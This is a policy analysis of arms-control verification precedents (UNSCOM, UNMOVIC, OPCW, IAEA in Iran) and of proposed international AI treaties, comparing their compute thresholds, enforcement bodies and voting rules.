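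In *Desert Fox Delivery* (1999), the defence analyst William Arkin counted 100 targets in the bombing of Iraq, of which 49 were palaces, security headquarters and other parts of the regime, and only 13 were connected with banned weapons. He wrote that the files UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting buildings became the basis for the files used to bomb them. If he was right, Iraq had good reason to fear inspections, although that fear was also a convenient excuse for resisting them. A register of the world's large data centres would likewise be useful for both inspecting and attacking them, especially under a treaty that allowed members to attack violators.

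Iraq refused to let the inspectors back, and none returned to look for banned weapons until November 2002. The governments that had justified bombing Iraq as a way to enforce inspections lost their best source of information about its weapons.

### A more independent successor

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to 0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). China's delegate said that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its permission. UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's rights of access but changed most of the arrangements that had made UNSCOM dependent on governments.

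| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent most of them | The UN employed nearly all of them |
| Equipment | Governments supplied most of it | The commission bought most of it |
| Intelligence | Governments supplied it, and American intelligence also gained from UNSCOM's eavesdropping | Governments could supply it but got nothing back |
| Samples for outside analysis | Sometimes only one national laboratory tested them | At least two laboratories tested them, and Iraq received a portion |

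Much of this was possible because Iraqi oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC from the start. The commission also trained its own inspectors and kept a list of them from more than 50 countries, so it could fill a team without asking governments to choose the members.

The Council was less successful in giving Iraq a reason to cooperate. If UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported full cooperation for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend economic sanctions for 120 days at a time. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing a renewal of the suspension. China's delegate asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of the sanctions ending. Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost three more years and readmitted them only when the United States was threatening to invade.

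By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had over 200 people in Iraq, and they had found no stockpiles. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. UNMOVIC's rules could not make a powerful state wait for its results, although they could keep governments from choosing its staff or taking its information.

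### Chemical weapons: one voting rule, two uses

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997. Its 193 member states all give up the same weapons, with no privileged group like the five nuclear powers. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. This is strong evidence that a ban with inspectors can work, although it covers only declared stockpiles. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, missed the final deadline of 2012 and were not punished.

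To address undeclared weapons, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. A government that requests one may reveal its intelligence sources, invite a retaliatory request, or embarrass itself if the inspectors find nothing. A strong legal right to inspect is therefore of limited use if governments must take political risks to invoke it, and the same would apply to AI agreements that rely on challenge inspections.

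In February 2002 the United States challenged the OPCW's independence by asking its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, to resign. He had won a second term by acclamation in May 2000. The United States accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. The American government denied this.

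Bustani's removal depended on the voting rules. On 21 March an American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council, with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed the support of two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, although fewer than half of the states present had voted to remove him.

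Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which also hears employment disputes for many other international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. It held that an organisation's officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could remove its head whenever they liked. It said only grave misconduct might justify removal, and then only after a fair hearing before an impartial body.

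The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 for moral injury, which he had said he would give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. It did not decide whether the conference had misused its authority under American pressure, because it had already found for him on other grounds. He did not ask for his job back. The judgment gave later directors a useful precedent, but it came more than a year after the United States got the change of director it wanted.

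In Syria, the same conference rule let members get around a Russian veto. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014. Chemical attacks continued, and the OPCW repeatedly reported that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

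At first, OPCW investigators could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN could name those responsible, but in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal. On 27 June 2018 a special session of the OPCW conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the users itself. The convention gives the OPCW no explicit power to assign blame, and Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and took over the Security Council's role. Supporters replied that an agency responsible for enforcing a ban must be able to identify violators.

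Russia had also tried to hack the OPCW. In October 2018, Dutch officials disclosed that they had caught four Russian military intelligence officers that April with equipment for hacking the organization's network in a car parked next to its headquarters.

In April 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, which Syria denied. A year later the conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. It could do little more alone, because only the Security Council could impose binding sanctions. OPCW teams gained wider access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in.

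### Iran and the IAEA

Iran is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has a right to inspect its nuclear material. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. This contained more than ten "significant quantities", each of which the IAEA considers might be enough for a first bomb. The agency had also spent years asking Iran about traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

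On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed and 11 members abstaining. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, of giving the attackers a pretext, and claimed that information from inspections had reached Israel. Grossi replied that his report had contained little new information, that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war. He also reminded the board that the IAEA's members had long held that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

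The timing supports Grossi on the cause of the war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The board's finding may still have made the attack easier to justify. No public evidence has established that inspectors passed secrets to Israel, which had many other sources in Iran. Israel did supply information to the IAEA, which investigated the undeclared sites partly using material that Israeli agents had stolen from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The agency checks such material against its own evidence, but it cannot stop a government that supplies leads from using the resulting report for its own ends.

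On 25 June, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The law took effect on 2 July and made further inspections depend on approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The agency's remaining inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections.

That agreement soon ran into a dispute over sanctions. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it included a "snapback" rule. If a party complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could therefore veto continued relief, and Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule on 28 August, and the sanctions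 returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void. Inspectors had visited some undamaged plants since the war but none of the three sites that the United States had bombed. For five months they had been unable to verify the uranium enriched to 60%.

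## The first draft treaties on AI: a cap, one permitted laboratory, a pause on a trigger

In the autumn of 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT, campaigners began drafting treaties to stop AI development. They hoped governments would take up their ideas at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom that November. One draft set the same limit for everyone, and another let a single international laboratory exceed it. A 2024 proposal would let all developers continue until government testers judged the risk too high. No government has adopted any of these plans.

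### A cap on training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the full text of a proposed Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time and now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The treaty sets two limits, measured in FLOP. States must prohibit anyone, including their armed forces, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24. Developers and users of systems between the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21, and the Moratorium Threshold must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they use.

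These limits were low. A single Nvidia H100 chip at peak speed performs 10^21 operations in about 12 days, and a thousand of them perform 10^24 in the same time. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took 500 times the Moratorium Threshold. The limits apply only to 32-bit operations, though, and developers do most training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading much of a modern training run would not count.

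In the companion paper *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) described 10^24 as roughly the size of ChatGPT. They argued that AI already matched people on difficult exams, that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and that the vast majority of AI work needed far less computation. These reasons support a limit near the 2023 level, but not 10^24 in particular. Developers have since gone far beyond that limit without the catastrophe that Miotti feared. Proponents can reply that nobody could have known this in advance.

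Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. Under his treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. To block the same capability after three years, the 10^24 limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 operations at the slowest rate of progress in Barnett's estimates. At the fastest rate, it would have to drop to about 5 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 could perform in about 80 minutes.

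A yearly meeting might be too slow for that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, mentions a suggestion to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Miotti's treaty also has no formula for lowering the limits and no voting rule for the meetings, so a state that wanted looser limits for its own companies could easily delay a decision.

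Falling thresholds would eventually cover ordinary computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that algorithmic improvements will, in the long run, probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Miotti wrote in June 2026 that the necessary resources might become too small to monitor within a few years, but he took this as a reason to ban superintelligence soon. His 2023 draft treaty defined "algorithmic improvement" without restricting it, so the cap could only have delayed superintelligence.

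The treaty would also have required every state to prepare for an emergency. A government would have to be able to halt a training run before or immediately after it crossed the Moratorium Threshold, and to cut off access to a dangerous model already in use. Miotti and Wasil called this a "kill switch" and wanted governments to hold a drill every few months. In one of their examples, officials would contact OpenAI and arrange to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. One country could adopt this measure alone, but it works only on models that a company runs on servers within reach, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

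The draft created no organisation to enforce any of this. Each state would report its own "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a phrase the draft does not define. If a state suspected anyone of building banned systems, it would report them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith on an international agency and on access for independent evaluators.

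Leaving the agency for later would probably have made the treaty easier to sign, and the draft could have taken effect 60 days after only two ratifications. But it put the ban before the controls, as Gromyko had proposed for atomic weapons in 1946. Its promise to negotiate in good faith was also open-ended, like the one on disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that lost patience could withdraw from the draft treaty on six months' notice.

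Miotti and Wasil hoped that governments would hold another summit on the treaty six months after the British one, and that most major AI powers would sign within a year, but none did. Some governments did write compute thresholds into law, but used them to decide which models needed oversight. Scholefield and colleagues note that the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, but no ban, on models above its "systemic risk" threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both thresholds are higher than the level at which Miotti wanted all work to stop.

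### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed barring everyone except one international laboratory from developing advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective, with member states jointly supporting it and sharing its benefits.

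Exclusivity meant that only MAGIC could train models above a threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any larger run. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. They cited an estimate that fewer than a hundred organisations, perhaps thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Later, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports to non-members. The first step relies heavily on cloud companies, some of which, such as Google, develop frontier models themselves.

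MAGIC's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them understandable and predictable. They would move on to more capable models only if they could prove the first ones safe. Otherwise they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and prison for leaking secrets. The paper suggested a neutral location such as Singapore. It cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a huge project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. A thief at MAGIC could do even more damage, because a copy of a model's weights is the finished product rather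 than a design for one.

States would support MAGIC through a treaty open to all countries, perhaps championed first by the United States and China. Members would share what it produced, which was expected to begin with scientific and medical discoveries made by narrow AI systems. If MAGIC later built safe general systems, members would share the profits from those too.

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a central laboratory partly because they distrusted plans to test models after training. A model might improve rapidly and become dangerous during training, so someone would have to monitor it constantly and be ready to stop the training. They also expected safer designs to be less capable at first, so a company using them would lose to its competitors. A laboratory with no competitors could accept the delay. The plan also gives scientists and smaller states a reason to join, which a plain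 ban does not.

Miotti and Wasil combined the laboratory with the compute cap. Their version of MAGIC would set both thresholds, certify the national regulators who supervised work between the two, and maintain the kill switch. It would be exempt from the upper threshold, so the enforcing body would have its own researchers, as Barnard and colleagues had wanted for atomic energy. Miotti's treaty text did not include the exemption, although it gave the future agency the task of researching highly powerful AI.

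*We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti's article for TIME, compares MAGIC to the physics laboratory CERN. Unlike CERN, MAGIC would have a legal monopoly, because Miotti's plan would make it illegal for anyone outside MAGIC to try to develop AGI. Any country may build a large particle collider, though few do because of the cost.

### Why exempt anyone?

Critics objected that the exemption undermines the case for the ban, which rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely. If that is true, an international laboratory cannot do it either, and guards and isolated computers may not contain a system far more capable than its makers. If the threshold is low enough to cross safely, states will want to cross it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. A rule with no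 exceptions is also easier to defend to a rival state than one that lets a favoured group continue.

The MAGIC proposal came closest to answering this objection with its rule that MAGIC would start from existing capabilities and stop if it could not prove safety. It described the aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". The rule answers part of the objection, because some of the danger comes from haste and MAGIC would have no rival to hurry it. But it works only if somebody can tell when a system is safe, and Miotti and Wasil conceded that experts do not know how to show this. The proposal's warning that models can become dangerous during training also applies to MAGIC's own training runs. Miotti's treaty text would let the agency lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely, so the people judging the evidence would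 work for the organisation that wanted to start building.

Another 2023 treaty blueprint, by Tolga Bilge, limited the exempt laboratory as well. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit makes the exemption less dangerous, but it also removes some of the reason for having the laboratory, because it prevents the laboratory from building the most powerful systems.

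The exemption could also concentrate power. If MAGIC succeeded, it would have the world's most capable AI while its members enforced a ban on everyone else. Whoever controlled the laboratory could then use this monopoly against the states that had agreed to stop.

Hausenloy and colleagues relied on open membership and shared benefits to prevent this, but did not propose voting rules or explain who would choose the laboratory's director. They accepted that, for security, the most advanced research might have to be limited to a few states, even if many joined the moratorium. Most members would then have to trust those few to share the results. Barnard and colleagues had wanted to spread atomic plants around the world so that no host country could seize them all, whereas MAGIC would concentrate its work in one laboratory, or at most a network of fewer than ten.

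Miotti's more recent proposals give the laboratory a smaller role or leave it out. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with Bilge and two others, proposed preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years and building stable international institutions, before turning to the science of powerful AI under human control. It still included a central laboratory, called GUARD. By June 2026 Miotti was calling for an international prohibition on superintelligence and did not mention a permitted laboratory. He wanted the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then agree with other countries on a "trust but verify" regime. Members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence.

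In 2026, Alex Amadori, a colleague of Miotti's at ControlAI, made an objection similar to the monopoly objection. He wrote that he did not trust any group of countries, "in the current state of the world", to create a "singleton", a single power that dominates all others. Scher and colleagues also considered a joint global project as an alternative to their 2025 draft, but preferred to prevent superintelligence altogether.

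The simpler demand for a ban has reached national legislatures, with bills in the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, put forward by Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimated that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing an international ban within a few years. This is weak evidence about the chances of a treaty, because it is a campaign's estimate of what it could do with more money.

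### A brake that engages on evidence

The 2023 plans would have stopped large training runs immediately, which would have been a big sacrifice if the danger was still far away. In November 2024, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory instead proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Development would continue until AI came too close to escaping human control. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would then halt potentially unsafe training within their borders. Barten built on "if-then commitments", an idea from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, in which people agree beforehand what to do if tests reveal a particular dangerous capability.

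*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a later argument for the plan, claims that the design solves the problem of timing by limiting development only when a serious threat is close. The design's main attraction is that a government that thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign without giving up much, since it would not expect the limits to apply soon.

The decision to stop would belong to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Barten thought they were best placed to make it, because they know how to test models and do not belong to the companies. Scholefield and colleagues, who include Barten, later worked out a procedure:

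1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. The paper does not propose a figure.
2. Developers above the threshold let an institute or another public body test their models during development. The testers can examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
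4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, states make sure that development of the model pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and it would not exempt an international laboratory.

The evidence for such a decision is weak. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. A high score is hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who suggested a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Such a trial might convince governments about misuse, but one for loss of control, the danger Barten had most in mind, is harder to design.

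Barten suggested letting developers continue if they could show that a model's risk of escaping control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure he took from nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper gives an American target of less than 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor's core, five times Barten's figure. Engineers can estimate reactor risks from decades of operation and the failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable records for AI. The risks would also add up across models. If 50 models each carried an independent risk of 0.002% a year, the total would be about 0.1% a year.

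The proposal is also unclear about whether a model must be shown to be safe or shown to be dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With tests this uncertain, an institute might often be unable to conclude either. The treaty would be close to a ban if developers had to stop in such cases, but it might stop very little if they could continue. The pause could also come too late, because a model could become dangerous between two tests. Barten himself warned that a breakthrough might lead to AGI within a few months of training.

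### If the institutes disagree or obey their governments

The proposal has no rule for disagreements between institutes. Governments may not let foreign testers examine their most sensitive models, so Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to accept each other's results. An American institute would then judge American models, and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Britain and the United States are close allies. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

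The signatories would have to decide how many institutes must agree before a model is stopped. Any government with an institute could halt its rivals' work if one institute's finding were enough, or protect its own companies if all the institutes had to agree. China would have little reason to accept a majority vote, because most of the institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list belong to the United States and its allies.

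The institutes are independent of the AI companies but not of their governments. A government that feared losing a race could replace an institute's director, cut its budget or change its task. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without needing anyone else's consent. Bustani lost his post at the OPCW despite the protection of an international organisation, and the head of a national institute would have less protection.

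Governments would also carry out any pause themselves, so a government that disliked its institute's finding could ignore it, and the proposal includes no penalty for doing so. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might conduct inspections to reduce suspicion between states. These inspections would help other governments discover that a pause had not happened.

A reader on an online forum complained that the plan left its crucial details to the institutes. Otto Barten (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause." The 2025 paper added a procedure but did not answer that question.

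### Who would hold each power

The table compares the three designs on the five powers that any body restricting AI needs. The MAGIC column includes Miotti and Wasil's additions.

| Power | Compute-cap treaty | MAGIC | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the limit | The treaty sets the first thresholds, and a future agency adjusts them | MAGIC sets and updates the thresholds | AI safety institutes set the threshold and judge the risk |
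| Monitor | States report their own chips until they agree on an agency | Cloud companies track training runs, and member states verify each other's enforcement | Institutes test models, cloud companies report computing use, and inspectors may visit sites |
| Judge violations | States report suspects to the Security Council and negotiate over disputes | No procedure for accusations against a state | Institutes judge models, but nobody has the task of judging states |
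| Enforce | Each state, within its borders | Member states, with export controls and sanctions against outsiders | Each state, within its borders |
| Lift the ban | The future agency, once it has evidence that it can build safely | MAGIC's researchers and world leaders, on similar evidence | No stated procedure, though the institutes would presumably have to be satisfied |

None of the three designs has a court or council of its own to decide whether a state has broken the agreement. This might matter little if a small country were accused, because the large powers could put pressure on it anyway. But if the United States or China accused the other of hiding a training run, the accused could deny it and no treaty body could settle the dispute.

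The power to lift the ban is safest with people who gain nothing from lifting it. Under the compute-cap treaty and MAGIC, the organisation that assessed the evidence could then build the banned systems itself. Safety institutes don't build models, so they have less reason to judge a model safe, unless their governments want domestic companies to win.

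## The US–China draft agreement of 2025: what it bans and who decides

The most detailed draft agreement so far leaves almost every decision to the governments of the United States and China. They would also judge any accusation against either country, a role that the proposals of 2023 and 2024 did not clearly assign. Four MIRI researchers released the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published a version in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

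The draft's fifteen articles would create a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, whose members promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it on their territory. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the agreement, and they describe the numbers in it as best guesses that negotiators should revise.

### Limits on training and chips

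The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for this ability before the model exists, so the working rules limit computation instead. The last column of the table shows how long each amount of computation would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside the monitoring system.

| Activity | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
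|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. A training run of that size would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. People could keep using models of any size trained before the agreement, but the separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

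Miotti's 2023 treaty had the same ceiling of 10^24 but applied it only to 32-bit operations, which would have missed much modern training. The 2025 draft covers that training by counting all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. "Scaling laws" relate training computation to a model's error in predicting text, but they do not directly predict the model's abilities. They also assume that training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. The thresholds are therefore a gamble that the methods available when the agreement starts cannot produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, and that any methods people later develop illegally cannot do so with 10^22 FLOP. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that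 the right decision is to brake.

How much the draft would restrict AI development depends on when it took effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when the draft appeared, which is still far below the 2025 frontier. But in December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would match 6 × 10^25 after one year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. The second figure is about seven times the computation used to train Grok 4, so the ceiling would no longer keep new models below the 2025 frontier.

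The rule on chips covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work on a task together, so an owner could not escape the rule by spreading them over several rooms. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters and put them in declared, monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips but might have to use them remotely.

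Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but expect this to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. The limit is so low because of what a cluster of 16 can do given enough time.

### Why sixteen chips lead to a ban on research

One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The time to reach each threshold at that speed is:

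10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming that the chips use less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed, and run at half that peak. They call this realistic but optimistic. Someone with an undeclared cluster could easily train a small model lawfully, but would need two years to reach the banned level and might be caught in that time.

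This leaves a gap between one week and two years. The owner would be breaking the reporting rule after the first week, and the run would reach 5 × 10^23 FLOP after a year. The gap may matter more for existing models, because the owner could download a capable one and reach the limit on further training in 73 days. The draft therefore relies on runs of this size being harmless, or on a whistleblower reporting them.

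It also relies on training methods not improving. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^22 FLOP will match today's 10^24 after *t* years, where:

3^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A week on 16 chips would then achieve what takes two years now. To keep the same protection, the agreement would have to shrink the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after the second and less than one after the third. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so home computers would reach the limit after roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they conclude that the agreement has to restrict research as well as computation.

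A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, an amount one H100 can perform in a little over a day. The reader argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on one. If the reader is right about how much computation is needed, the draft's only protection would be its research ban, which might stop people from discovering the method.

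### Research bans and exemptions

Article VIII restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation it needs. It also restricts methods for training across many scattered sites, new ways of making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. A research division in the agreement's technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

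Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The distinction will often be hard to draw, because a better way of training a model to design drugs may also work for a language model. The draft avoids part of the problem by limiting training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved methods, so inspectors would not have to decide whether an unfamiliar method was dangerous.

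Scher and colleagues take American nuclear law as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the First Amendment, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger and more open field, whose top conferences draw about 70,000 people.

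The technical body could let specialised runs, such as safety tests or medical projects, exceed 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

The draft would let existing models keep running because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that using them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is out of date because AI now does part of the research at leading laboratories. They had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. This would require more intrusive monitoring, and they did not know how difficult that would be. States signing the draft today would have to solve this problem first, or their AI systems could continue the research that people were banned from doing.

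### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and according to MIRI's summary, they may remain the only ones. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would handle the daily work. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

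The consensus rule would give the director-general some protection. The United States got Bustani dismissed from the OPCW by winning a vote of the member states, but under this draft neither government could remove a director-general alone. Either could still refuse to renew the director-general's term or approve a budget, which only Council members would fund.

The consensus rule is more troubling when the Council has to judge a violation. The draft does not make an accused member stand aside, so the Council could not rule against the United States or China without that country's own vote, and in practice could rule only against other countries. Either could also block an inspection of its own sites. If the United States thought China was cheating, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide alone how to respond. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist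 on checking each other independently anyway, and they are probably right, but the agreement still gives no one the power to settle a dispute between the two countries, which is the most important kind it could face.

If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. The text is unclear on whether a single member could veto it sooner.

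Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does protect the numbers, but a fixed ceiling becomes looser in effect if methods improve despite the research ban. A government that wanted looser limits could then get them by refusing to tighten the old ones. Both governments would therefore have to keep agreeing to tighten the limits for the halt to remain as strict as it was at the start.

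Other members would have even less control over changes to the agreement. The Council could amend any article, including the ones on force and withdrawal, and the amendment would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed to it. The Council would have to send the other members an explanation of each proposed amendment. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment to the UN Charter, by contrast, binds all members only after two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it.

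### The earlier version, with an agency

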